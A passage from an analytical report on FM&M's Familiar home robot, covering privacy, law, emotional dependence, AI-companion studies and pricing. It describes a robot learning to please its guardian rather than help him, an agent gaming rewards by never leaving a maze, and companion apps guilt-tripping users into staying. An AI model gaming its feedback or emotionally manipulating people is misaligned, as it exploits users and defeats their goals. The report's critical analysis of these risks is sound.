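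His claim is more plausible if he means that nobody could have fitted all of it onto an affordable robot. VLingNav and the robot built by Muhtadin and colleagues both relied on models running on outside computers, while FM&M says the Familiar doesn't need one. Small models have been improving quickly, and AI programming tools may well have let FM&M's engineers finish years of work in months. The company could test the claim by giving the same few hundred household situations to its current model and to the best small model available in November 2025, then publishing how often independent judges found each model's decisions sensible.

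## Cameras and microphones in the home

A Familiar has to watch and listen for most of the day to notice that someone has had a bad day. Angle told TechRadar that the robot is "always awake and alive", even while it recharges, and that it will recognize members of the family. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, in *House Robots Are Coming—and They Will Be Dangerously Cute*, describes it as "logging information about its owners" while it moves from room to room. FM&M has made five commitments about that information, most of them in Angle's interview with Koetsier.

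- All the computing takes place on the robot.
- The robot does not stream video or audio to the cloud, meaning to outside servers.
- It works without an internet connection, apart from new features.
- Sharing data with the company is optional.
- A guardian who has shared data can opt out at any time, and FM&M will then delete it.

Other statements are less definite. Fox News reports that private data does not need to stream "constantly", which would allow it to stream sometimes. Familiar Machines & Magic says its design "prioritizes" on-device AI and that it has "clear data governance guardrails", but doesn't describe the guardrails.

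Even Angle's version has a gap. It covers video and audio, but the robot also turns speech into text and forms memories. A note that a couple argued on Tuesday could reveal more than an hour of footage. IEEE Spectrum reports a broader promise that the robot does not stream "private data". FM&M should say whether that includes transcripts, memories and the robot's guesses about people's moods.

Angle told TechRadar that surveillance was not "viewed as a launch feature" and that FM&M was not marketing the robot as a security product. His wording leaves room to add surveillance later. He told Koetsier that a future Familiar for older people could offer "activity monitoring", which usually means letting a relative or carer know what the person has been doing.

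### What on-device computing protects against

If recordings never reach FM&M, its employees can't watch them, hackers who break into its servers won't find them, and the police can't get them from the company. That is an advantage over Moxie, the children's robot, which relied on OpenAI's software for its answers. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* raised concerns about this, even though Moxie's maker said OpenAI did not store the conversations.

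The memories still exist, and whoever has the robot may be able to get at them. Unlike a phone, a Familiar can't require a passcode before it greets people. FM&M should encrypt the robot's memory so that a thief can't remove the storage and read it, and provide a reliable way to erase everything before a sale or repair. Sony's scheme for passing used Aibos to nursing homes shows that a robot pet can easily end up with strangers.

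The robot's memories can also be used in court. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) explains that laws against secret recording extend to devices such as robot vacuums, but that the recordings can still become evidence. It opens with a husband in Taiwan who suspected his wife of having an affair. On-device computing offers little protection in a case like that, because the person who wants the information lives in the same house. A guardian will need some way to change the robot's settings, and FM&M has not said whether the guardian will also be able to read what the robot remembers about everyone else.

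Visitors have even less control. Moxie's privacy terms warned that it might record anyone within range, but a visiting friend probably would not have read them. Amazon's Astro at least gives people in the room a signal. Amazon says a light on its periscope turns green when it streams video to the cloud and blue when it records a voice request. A Familiar could close its eyes and physically cover its cameras when someone asks for privacy, which would suit its character and be easy for visitors to understand.

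In IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot CEO Colin Angle on Privacy and Robots in the Home* (2017), Angle argued that a camera on a robot could be better for privacy than one on a wall. "When the robot isn't in the room with you, it can't see you," he said, comparing the robot to a butler. This argument applies much less well to the Familiar, which FM&M designed to follow people around, than to a vacuum cleaner that finishes the kitchen and leaves.

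A software update could make the robot start sending out data that previously stayed on it. A guardian could prevent this by disconnecting the robot, but may then miss security fixes. Those fixes matter because researchers have found flaws in other home robots that could let outsiders use their cameras or controls. FM&M could reduce this conflict by letting guardians install security updates without accepting new features.

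A company can also change its policy. Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, was asked to promise that its face-recognition feature would always be off by default. It did not make that promise, but replied that customers "have control" over whether to turn the feature on (Ring, 2025). A new owner may also have different plans. When Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in 2022, iRobot told IEEE Spectrum that Angle's 2017 views on privacy "remain true". Picea has since bought iRobot instead, and Angle no longer has any say in what the company does with customers' data. FM&M could write its commitments into the sales contract and make them binding on any buyer of the company.

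### The Roomba images that ended up on Facebook

The best-known privacy failure at iRobot happened while Angle was in charge. In 2020, development versions of the Roomba took pictures inside the homes of testers and employees. iRobot sent the pictures to outside firms to have the objects in them labelled, so that software could learn to recognize those objects. One of the firms, Scale AI, received more than two million images, according to HotHardware, and its contractors in Venezuela posted some of them in Facebook and Discord groups.

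MIT Technology Review obtained 15 of the images and published its investigation in December 2022. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another a boy of about eight or nine. The reporter, Eileen Guo, explained in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the workers had wanted help identifying unfamiliar objects in foreign homes and had not meant to violate anyone's privacy. Someone had added a note to the picture of the woman telling the workers not to label it because it was included only for context.

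iRobot replied that the images came from paid data collectors and employees, not customers. The robots had stickers warning that they were recording, and the company had encouraged testers to keep anything sensitive out of view, including children. It said its retail J-series vacuums immediately deleted any image in which they detected a person. It ended its contract with Scale AI and said it had informed the people in the 15 images. Angle defended the wider practice in a LinkedIn post, writing in iRobot's *Building Smart Robots Requires Responsible Development* that better robots "will always require the collection of real-world data".

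Nearly a dozen testers then came forward to say that they had not given meaningful consent. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examined the agreement that several of them had signed. The agreement allowed iRobot to use their images for machine learning and mentioned outside service providers, but contained no explicit statement that other people would look at the images. Some testers had received gift cards worth as little as $30. iRobot said that tests involving labelled images had additional terms, but would not share the agreements for the leaked images.

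Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy campaigner, pointed out that the agreement left one tester to consent for everyone in the home. A guardian who turned on data sharing for a Familiar would also be consenting for everyone, unless FM&M asked the other adults too.

Angle was right that the leak did not involve customers, and his 2017 statement that images never left the robot concerned a retail Roomba. The case matters for FM&M because its commitments likewise describe the finished product, and it will have to test the Familiar in real homes before selling it. The company also says that its platform "improves through real-world use", which is hard without learning from that use. It has not said what its testers agree to, who sees their recordings or whether it hires outside labellers.

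The leak also shows that deleting data on request has limits. FM&M can erase its own copy of a recording, but not a screenshot that a contractor has already taken. If it has trained a model on the recording, it may have to retrain the model to remove the recording's influence.

### Loyal to its guardian or to its seller?

Salon's *AI-enabled pets are here. Does anyone want them?* raised a question that the robot's name invites: would it be loyal to its owner or to the company that sells it? One reason Salon gave for suspicion was that Amazon's Alexa had kept children's voice recordings that were supposedly deleted.

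FM&M does not appear to have replied to Salon directly. Angle had already told IEEE Spectrum that the robot would be "hyper-loyal to you", and Ira Renfrew later told BBC Science Focus that the company had "no business model that profits from your time and engagement with the Familiar". This is a useful commitment, because a company that earned more the longer people used the robot would have a reason to make it hold their attention. But it doesn't rule out making money from data, and Renfrew did not say that it did.

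Privacy is a harder question when someone other than the guardian buys the robot. Public agencies already supply ElliQ to older people, and an insurer might do the same with a Familiar, then want to know whether the guardian was going for walks. A robot loyal to its guardian would keep that private unless the guardian agreed to share it, but the agreement would hardly be voluntary if refusing meant giving the robot back.

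### Emotion recognition under European law

The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a face or voice, to identify or infer someone's emotions or intentions. Inferring from a smile that someone is happy meets this definition, but only detecting the smile does not. The Familiar would therefore almost certainly count, even if its inferences were often wrong.

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover homes. A care home is also a workplace, so a Familiar there might have to read the residents' moods but not the staff's, which would be awkward to build.

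Outside the banned settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk. The maker must assess and reduce risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The accuracy figure could be especially useful to buyers because FM&M has published no error rates. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028.

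If FM&M launched the Familiar in Europe before the December deadline, the high-risk rules would generally not cover that model unless the company later changed its design significantly. A major update to the AI might count as a significant change.

Since August 2026, the Act has also required organizations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. It exempts people using AI for personal purposes, so a care home with a Familiar would have to tell its visitors, but a guardian at home would not.

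The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, covers personal data that a company receives. It gives people the right to see that data and, in many cases, to have it deleted. The law matters less for memories that stay on a guardian's robot.

### Privacy law in the United States

American protection depends more on what a company has promised. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair practices, but unfairness is harder to prove because it requires evidence of harm, as Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports explains in Kowatek's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*. Angle's specific promises therefore protect guardians more than the unspecified "guardrails" do. If FM&M streamed video after saying it didn't, the commission would have a fairly simple case for deception.

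Some states go further. According to reports cited in questions to Ring, Amazon would not offer its face-recognition feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of their biometric laws. The questions also mentioned about 16 states that require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect face or voice data without written consent. But in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over fingerprints and face data that stayed on users' devices. That reasoning could help FM&M if the Familiar keeps its family's face data on the robot.

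Laws against secret recording could affect the Familiar's guardians. Federal law generally allows people to record conversations they are part of, but some states require everyone's consent. Fradella and colleagues discuss home robots under these laws. The Familiar may raise an additional question because it transcribes speech even when its guardian is in another room. It could transcribe two visitors talking alone in the kitchen, who may not have consented.

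The main federal law for children under 13, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), requires a parent's consent for an online service to collect a child's personal data if the service is aimed at children or its operator knows the user is a child. Updated rules, which most companies had to follow by April 2026, added voiceprints and face templates to the data covered and prohibited keeping children's data indefinitely. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle federal charges over the Alexa recordings that Salon mentioned.

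FM&M says the Familiar is for adults. The company may not be collecting any data from children if all data stays on the robot, but that changes if a parent turns on sharing. FM&M would have reason to expect that the shared data might include a child's voice, because Angle has promoted the robot as a way to help children.

### Which promises could an outsider check?

The simplest claim to test is that the robot works offline. A reviewer could disconnect one Familiar for a month, leave another connected, and compare how well each learned a household's routine. The same approach would show whether the robot works less well when its owner refuses to share data. If it does, sharing would be optional only in a narrow sense.

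Checking whether the robot secretly sends video is fairly easy too. At one megabit per second, a modest rate for compressed video, an hour of footage is about 450 megabytes, which would show up on a home router. A reviewer should also open the robot to make sure it has no mobile connection that bypasses the router.

Text is much easier to hide. A hundred notes a day of 100 characters each would total less than 4 megabytes a year, about the size of one phone photo. Encryption would make them look like any other traffic, such as a check for updates. Independent researchers would have to inspect the software itself to rule this out, and again after major updates.

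Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* says that a security firm hired by Mozilla tested a Roomba i3 in 2022 and found "no issues of any kind". The leaked images became public that same year. They came from modified development robots and escaped through a contractor, so a test of a robot bought in a shop could not have found the leak.

FM&M's promise to delete data is the hardest one for outsiders to verify. Guardians in Europe, and in states such as California, could ask the company for a copy of their data before opting out and again afterwards, but they would have to trust that the second copy was complete. An auditor with access to the company's servers, backups and labelling contracts could check whether the data had been deleted. FM&M should allow such an audit before any guardian turns on sharing, and publish the results for both testers' and customers' data.

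## Emotional attachment and dependence

Even if a Familiar never sent any data to FM&M, it could still change how its guardian lives, and the company is counting on this. Angle told Koetsier that if the robot builds a relationship with someone, it "has more influence to encourage healthy behavior". Critics worry about who controls that influence and whether people will give up human company for the robot's.

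### The objections and FM&M's answers

In his *Wall Street Journal* essay, Calo argues that people bond easily with cute, furry things and may let down their guard as a result. *Human vulnerability to 'cuteness' could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026), a summary from the Tech Policy Lab, the University of Washington group he helps run, mentions three sources of risk: the robot's internet connection, control by outsiders and the influence of its AI. Calo's basic complaint about any technology in the home is that "someone else designed and controls it". Lacey and Caudwell (2017) gave a similar warning about the previous generation of home robots in *Super cute home robots are coming*.

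In an earlier essay on the Stanford CIS website, Calo describes Nursebot, a robot that reminded patients to take their pills. Patients usually ignored the first version, which was boxy and had an unnatural voice. When the team made it more humanlike and called it Pearl, patients responded almost as if a nurse had asked them. This supports both Angle and Calo, since a robot that can get people to take their medicine can probably also get them to do things that are bad for them.

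Keeping the AI on the robot does not answer Calo's objection, because FM&M still writes the software. Suppose an update made the Familiar limp whenever its guardian put off a paid repair. No data would leave the house, but the company would be using the guardian's affection to make money. FM&M could publish a list of things it will never use the robot's charm for, starting with sales, and let outside researchers check each update against it.

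The Verge's reviewer raised a different concern, that a robot could become as big a barrier to human contact as screens are. Angle told TechFirst that the Familiar is "not really trying to be a companion" and is meant to get people out to meet others. BBC Science Focus asked Renfrew whether the robot would replace one digital distraction with another. He replied that if it were built to capture attention, "we would just have made a screen in a different shape", and compared it to an Apple Watch or an Oura ring, which track people's health. Unlike a watch, though, the robot could make its owner feel guilty about putting it away.

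Morgan Pope came closest to addressing Calo's concern, though he spoke on the day of the unveiling, before Calo's essay appeared. He told IEEE Spectrum that FM&M must "do no harm", including by not causing "unhealthy dependency" or monopolizing people's attention as a phone does. These are good aims, but FM&M has not said how it would recognize dependence. It could ask guardians whether they have turned down invitations so they could stay with the robot, or how they coped when it was away for repair.

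Kate Darling, a robot ethicist, offers a more general reply in her book *The New Breed*. According to Times Higher Education, she thinks people fear that robots will replace friends and lovers because they compare robots with humans, when animals are a better comparison. Few people expect a dog to replace its owner's friends. But a dog also gets its owner outside in all weather and talking to other dog owners, and a robot that has to stay out of the rain may do less of this.

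### When a robot learns to please

Angle wants guardians to spend time petting the robot, and Renfrew wants them to be more connected to their lives. These aims are compatible in principle, since the bond is meant to serve the robot's other goals. They are harder to reconcile in practice because the Familiar also learns from people's reactions, and it can detect petting immediately, while a guardian's friendships develop over months and mostly out of its sight.

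Suppose a man asks his Familiar to help him get to choir practice on Thursdays. The robot earns one point when he strokes it and loses one when he pushes it away. If it curls up beside him, he strokes it every ten minutes, so it earns 12 points in two hours. If it goes to the door to remind him, half the time he strokes it once and leaves, and it earns one point for the whole evening. The other half, he pushes it away but then strokes it on the sofa for the usual 12 points, so it ends up with 11. Going to the door therefore earns an average of 6 points, compared with 12 for curling up, so a robot that learned only from these points would stop reminding him.

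This could happen even if the robot read his mood correctly. The points are misleading because he really does enjoy the robot's company.

Brad Knox, who studies how machines learn from human feedback, found a similar problem in a simpler setting. In O'Reilly's *Brad Knox on creating a strong illusion of life*, he describes people using rewards and punishments to train a software agent to leave a maze. They rewarded it for getting closer to the exit. The agent learned that reaching the exit would end its rewards and that staying in the maze would let it collect more, so it never left. The Familiar's rewards similarly end when its guardian goes out for the evening.

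FM&M could add a bonus for getting the man to choir practice, but in this example it would have to exceed 12 points, the value of a whole evening of strokes. The right amount would differ for every guardian, and the robot could detect only that he had left the house, not where he went.

Letting him set the goal himself would be safer, with a limit of, say, two reminders each Thursday. His reactions would then teach the robot only whether he prefers a pat or a hopeful look from the doorway. FM&M could check whether the robot still gave as many reminders after six months as in the first month. If the number had fallen and he had not changed his settings, the robot had probably learned to please him rather than help him.

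### Do robot pets depend on self-deception?

Philosophers were arguing about robot pets long before the Familiar. Robert Sparrow made the best-known case against such pets in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), while Sony was still selling the first Aibo.

1. A robot pet can benefit its owner significantly only if the owner thinks of it as a real companion that cares about them.
2. The robot has no feelings and cares about nobody.
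3. The owner therefore has to hold a false belief to get the benefit.
4. People have a duty, though a weak one, to see the world accurately, and indulging in this kind of sentimentality violates it.
5. It is therefore wrong to design and sell robots that encourage the false belief.

Most replies dispute the first premise. Raffaele Rodogno, in *Social Robots, Fiction, and Sentimentality* (2016), compares robots to fiction. People cry at films without believing that anybody has died, so perhaps they can enjoy a robot's greeting without believing that it missed them. The Familiar also offers benefits that don't depend on beliefs about its feelings, such as the exercise someone gets if it prompts them to take a walk.

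The comparison with fiction is convincing for an evening with a robot, but less so for years of living with one. A film ends and its characters never respond to the viewer, whereas the Familiar responds all day. FM&M also encourages the belief Sparrow objects to. In Koetsier's transcript, the narrator of the company's video says, "You care for it, and it cares for you." The company could drop "and it cares for you" without changing the robot.

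The fourth premise is also questionable. Many harmless pleasures involve a little self-deception, and relief from severe loneliness could easily outweigh a weak duty to be accurate. Even if Sparrow is right about the duty, it doesn't follow that selling the robot is wrong in every case.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle worries that people will come to think a robot's show of care is enough, even when they know it is a robot. This worry is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken. Turkle (2007) asks whether care and companionship are among the tasks that "only befit living creatures", and whether a machine can offer an authentic relationship. She discusses Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. ASME's *The Robotic Moment* retells her story of a student, Anne, who said she would trade her boyfriend for a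 sophisticated robot if it could show "caring behavior".

How much that matters depends on what the person gives up. Anne was ready to give up a boyfriend, whereas someone who goes weeks without seeing anyone might give up very little. This part of the dispute depends on whether artificial companions replace human contact, which researchers can test.

### Experiments with AI companions

So far, researchers have tested this mostly with chatbots. In one of the best-known trials, researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The participants and the chatbot exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per participant a day.

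None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people or dependence on the chatbot. People who chose to use it more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether having one was better or worse than having none.

A much larger French experiment did have a comparison group. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 adults took part, half in each group. Those who talked to the AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group.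 They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

This is the strongest evidence yet that AI conversations can cause harm, although the harm may be small. Groups of about 6,200 people are large enough, by the rule of thumb for trial sizes, to detect an effect size of roughly 0.05, a quarter of what researchers usually call small. Participants were also asked to have these conversations whether or not they wanted to, so the experiment is weaker evidence about people who seek them out.

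The participants enjoyed the conversations even as they grew lonelier. This is a warning for FM&M, because guardians could also spend hours happily petting a Familiar and end up lonelier, and Angle's measure of success would not show it.

Smaller trials have found less harm. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no significant difference to their loneliness or social health. People who attributed more humanlike qualities to Replika, such as consciousness, reported larger effects on their relationships, for better or worse. This lends some support to Sparrow's first premise, since the chatbot seemed to matter more to people who saw a mind in it. But people were not randomly assigned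 to see Replika as humanlike, and they estimated the effects themselves.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year students. Each day they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, though chatting with Sam improved mood more than journaling did.

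Other experiments have found short-term benefits. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes one in which a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Julian De Freitas, who worked on that research, reviews the wider evidence in a working paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). He notes that the benefit lasted through a week of daily conversations but did not build up, so a chatbot could cheer someone up each evening without making them less lonely after a month.

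Longer studies suggest harm but can't establish it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a chatbot service, for about a year and found that sustained use for companionship predicted less human contact, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and the researchers adjusted for the dropouts but could not know how they were doing. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on another year-long study, which suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots, which may then make them lonelier.

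### What carries over to a robot that doesn't speak

Some possible causes of harm depend on conversation. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI might reinforce people's grievances or prolong their brooding, making them less likely to call somebody or go out. The Familiar doesn't talk, so it can't agree with a guardian who complains that their sister is selfish. But Fox News describes it as a possible "non-judgmental presence when you need to vent", and if it nuzzles guardians after every complaint, they could still feel less need to call a friend.

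Unlike a chatbot, the Familiar might also give people something to look after. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial, told UBC Psychology that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". Angle told Koetsier that many of the people most enthusiastic about the Familiar are pet owners who like caring for things, and guardians will have to help keep it running. If Li is right about what was missing, a robot that needs care could do more for loneliness than a chatbot that only gives support.

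But a companion's need for care can also make it hard to leave. De Freitas argues that AI companions can exploit both people's desire for comfort and their desire to look after others. He cites an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment, such tactics kept people talking longer.

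A robot could discourage its guardian from leaving without using words, by whimpering when they pick up the car keys, letting its ears droop or lying down in front of the door. In 2007, Ugobe's robot dinosaur Pleo drooped as if lonely, without generative AI. Angle told IEEE Spectrum that the Familiar "wants attention", so FM&M needs to decide how it behaves when it doesn't get any.

A sensible rule would be to let the robot look scared near an open flame, where the danger is real, but never hurt or lonely when someone leaves. It could see its guardian off as cheerfully as it greets them on their return. FM&M could test this by asking guardians whether they feel guilty about going out. De Freitas predicts that this kind of guilt helps explain why some people replace human contact with AI, in addition to the effect of seeking comfort.

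Exposure also differs. The chatbot trials asked people for as little as five minutes of use a day, while a Familiar would be around for most of the day. That could increase any harm, but people might also get used to the robot and pay it little attention. The chatbot results therefore can't predict how living with a Familiar would affect people.

### Children

FM&M says the Familiar is for adults, but Angle suggested to Business Insider that it could play with a five-year-old who would otherwise be on an iPad. A robot that encourages a child to run around may well be better than another hour of videos. It would be a worse substitute for playing with other children, who argue, get bored and want their turn.

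Young children are also less able to enjoy the robot as a kind of fiction. For *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. An experimenter then interrupted the robot's turn in a game and put it in a closet, over its objections. Most of the children later told interviewers that the robot had feelings and could be a friend. The researchers had Robovie protest aloud, so a silent robot might have less effect. But these children were older than Angle's five-year-old and had known the robot for only a few minutes.

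In a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, cited by De Freitas, 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation. The Familiar can't hold such a conversation, so it lacks one of the main attractions of AI companions and some of their danger. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions* warns parents that a troubled child could become dependent on the immediate relief these systems offer. A robot could offer that kind of relief without speaking.

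Parents should be able to set hours when the Familiar goes to its charger and stays there. It should leave a child's room without fuss when told to, and never compete with a visiting friend for the child's attention. A five-year-old who thinks the robot will be sad can't be expected to ignore it and go out to play.

### People with dementia

The reply that people can enjoy a robot while knowing what it is doesn't work for someone who can't remember that it is a robot. Sparrow's argument also changes, because a person who can no longer keep track of the facts can hardly have a duty to do so. The responsibility then falls on the relatives and care staff who bring the robot into the home.

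They don't need to correct the person every time the person talks to the robot as if it were alive, but they should answer honestly if asked. The false belief matters less than any distress it causes. Someone who takes the Familiar for a living animal might try to feed it or search for it at night while it charges. The robot's frightened expression could be especially upsetting to a person who sees that something is wrong but can't work out what.

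Attachment may also be stronger when a person has few others to care for. De Freitas says older people who have lost relatives or pets are particularly vulnerable to a companion that seems to need them. They may also have the most to gain, for the same reason. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student trial, told UBC Psychology that AI companions might be valuable to isolated people such as older adults, who have fewer opportunities to meet others than students do.

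The robot could also affect other people's behavior. A daughter who knows her mother has a Familiar may feel less guilty about missing a visit, and a care home may decide it needs fewer staff in the afternoon. The person with dementia could then lose human contact even if they never preferred the robot to people. Trials should measure visits and staff time as well as how the person responds to the robot.

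### Do laws on AI companions cover the Familiar?

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems with a "natural language interface" that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a person's social needs. The Familiar meets part of this definition, since it understands speech and FM&M wants it to sustain a relationship. But it probably falls outside the law because it answers with movements and animal-like sounds. A lawyer could argue that a comforting response to a sad sentence is humanlike even without words, and no court appears to have settled the question.

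The law's requirements are also written for products that converse with users. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding when someone mentions suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. If FM&M later gives the Familiar a voice, the company will almost certainly have to comply.

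New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is even less likely to apply. It covers systems that, among other things, ask people unprompted questions about their emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters, and the Familiar can do neither.

European law depends less on speech. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits people's age or disability, to distort their behavior in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A robot that whimpered to keep a person with dementia from leaving the house could break this rule. One that made a healthy adult feel slightly guilty about going out to dinner probably would not, because the harm would be too small.

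None of these laws settles what a silent robot should do if its guardian talks about suicide. The Familiar may understand the words, but it can't give a crisis line's number, and FM&M may never know what it heard. The robot could fetch someone else in the house or, if its guardian has agreed in advance, send an alert to a chosen friend. The alert would need an exception to the company's privacy promises, and FM&M should explain that choice to guardians during setup.

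## Price, competitors and the planned sale in 2027

FM&M plans to start selling the Familiar in 2027, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have announced a price or begun taking orders. Angle told Koetsier that the product "launches next year—May the 4th". He may have meant 4 May 2027, or been joking about the date of the unveiling, 4 May 2026. Fox News reported that the company had not set a release date.

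According to Semafor, Angle said he had learned from iRobot's mistakes and intends to change the high initial cost of its robots. FM&M would charge guardians less upfront and add a subscription, which should earn the company more in the long run. Particle.news' *Roomba Creator Unveils Startup and Furry AI Companion Prototype* describes the subscription as monthly.

### What "the cost of a pet" could mean

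Angle told Business Insider that the Familiar's upfront price would be comparable to buying a pet, but told Koetsier that the cost of ownership would be similar, which also includes later expenses. Even the upfront comparison is vague, since a shelter cat can cost almost nothing and a pedigree puppy several thousand dollars. Salon called the pet comparison "so broad as to feel deliberately meaningless".

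IEEE Spectrum cited low-end costs of about $65 a month for keeping a cat and closer to $100 for a dog. That comes to about $780 a year for a cat and close to $1,200 for a dog.

| Period | Cat at $65 a month | Dog at $100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2,340 | $3,600 |
| 5 years | $3,900 | $6,000 |
| 10 years | $7,800 | $12,000 |

Koetsier suggested a purchase price of $1,000 to $2,500 during the interview, and Angle answered only by comparing the cost to that of a pet. If Koetsier's guess is right and the Familiar costs as much as a dog over five years, the subscription would be between $58 and $83 a month. If it is meant to cost as much as a cat over three years, a $2,500 robot would exceed that amount before any subscription payments.

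The comparison also depends on how long the robot lasts. Many dogs live for more than ten years, and FM&M has not said how long it expects a Familiar to work. A guardian who had to replace a $2,500 robot after five years would pay about $42 a month for the hardware alone.

Angle counts pet owners among the keenest potential buyers. For them, the Familiar would be an extra expense on top of the dog, so a price that seems reasonable to someone choosing between the two could still put them off.

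### What an unpaid subscription might do to the robot

Kata Friends, a robot already on sale, shows why the terms of the subscription matter. It is a plump, bear-like robot on three wheels from SwitchBot, a Chinese maker of smart-home devices. It costs $699 in the United States. In Japan, according to Have a Good Holiday, it costs 129,800 yen plus at least 1,980 yen a month, and core features, including "basic activity", require the monthly plan. Five years of the cheapest plan would cost 118,800 yen, nearly as much as the robot.

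Davis (2026), in *SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review*, found the robot charming. After a few days it would chirp and rush forward, waving its arms, when it saw Davis or Davis's child. But Davis also calls it "totally useless without a subscription" and lists "It made my kid cry" among its faults.

Kata Friends runs its AI on the robot, and its basic behaviors don't need the internet, so buyers can't tell from FM&M's promise that the Familiar works offline whether it will work if they stop paying. FM&M should clarify this before it takes orders. A fair arrangement would let the Familiar keep walking, greeting people and remembering them after payments stop, and charge only for repairs and new features.

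Maintenance and repairs for the Familiar could cost a lot. SwitchBot recommends maintaining all the motors, the battery and the sensors of its KATA Friends every year. SwitchBot's *KATA Friends Companion Care* lists a full check-up at $329.99 and a fur replacement and cleaning at $85.99 for owners on its basic plan. Getting both once a year would cost about $35 a month, more than half of IEEE Spectrum's figure for a cat. A repair outside the warranty costs $269.99. The Familiar may need more maintenance than KATA Friends because its legs have to hold it up.

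SwitchBot also warns that a replacement robot will not keep the memories of the original. This would be a serious loss for a guardian whose Familiar had spent three years learning their habits. OlloBot, a Hong Kong company, has given its companion robot a removable memory module, which might avoid the problem. FM&M has not said whether memories can move from one Familiar to another.

A subscription also complicates Renfrew's statement that FM&M has no business model that profits from a guardian's time with the robot. With a flat fee, the company earns the same whether a guardian strokes the robot for five minutes a day or five hours. But it would profit from a guardian who was too attached to the robot to cancel. FM&M should make cancelling easy and make sure the robot never begs anyone to stay subscribed.

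### A million Familiars and all the Roombas

Angle told Crowe that selling a million Familiars would have "more economic value than all of the Roombas ever sold" by a large margin. The revenue in iRobot's annual reports for 2002 to 2024 adds up to roughly $14 billion, including about $1.6 billion in 2021, a figure also given in Asplund's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*. Some of the total came from military robots and floor-washing machines, so the Roomba's share was probably around $12 billion.

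Each of a million Familiars would therefore have to bring in $12,000 to match the Roomba. That is what a dog costs over ten years at $100 a month. A million guardians paying $100 a month would bring in $3.6 billion over three years and $6 billion over five, which is half the Roomba's total. To beat the Roomba by a large margin, FM&M would have to charge much more than IEEE Spectrum's figures or keep its guardians paying for well over a decade.

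Those totals assume that nobody cancels. If a Familiar cost $1,500 plus $60 a month, and 3% of the remaining subscribers left each month, the average guardian would make about 28 monthly payments in five years instead of 60. That guardian would pay about $3,200, including the robot, and a million guardians would bring in $3.2 billion.

The comparison already favors FM&M, because iRobot sold many Roombas through shops that kept part of what customers paid, and much of iRobot's revenue dates from years when a dollar bought more.

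Angle said "economic value", which might mean profit or the benefit to guardians rather than revenue. His claim could be closer to true for profit, because subscriptions can be more profitable than selling vacuum cleaners through retailers. FM&M has not published the costs or prices needed to check this. FM&M would also have to sell more than six times as many robots as Sony sold of the original Aibo.

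### Half of a $5 trillion market

Angle told Koetsier that physical AI, the use of AI to control machines that act in the physical world, has a total addressable market of $5 trillion over the next couple of decades. A total addressable market is the most that businesses could earn if every possible customer bought. He said half of it lies in industrial work and the other $2.5 trillion in "emotional work", such as keeping people company and helping them with their routines.

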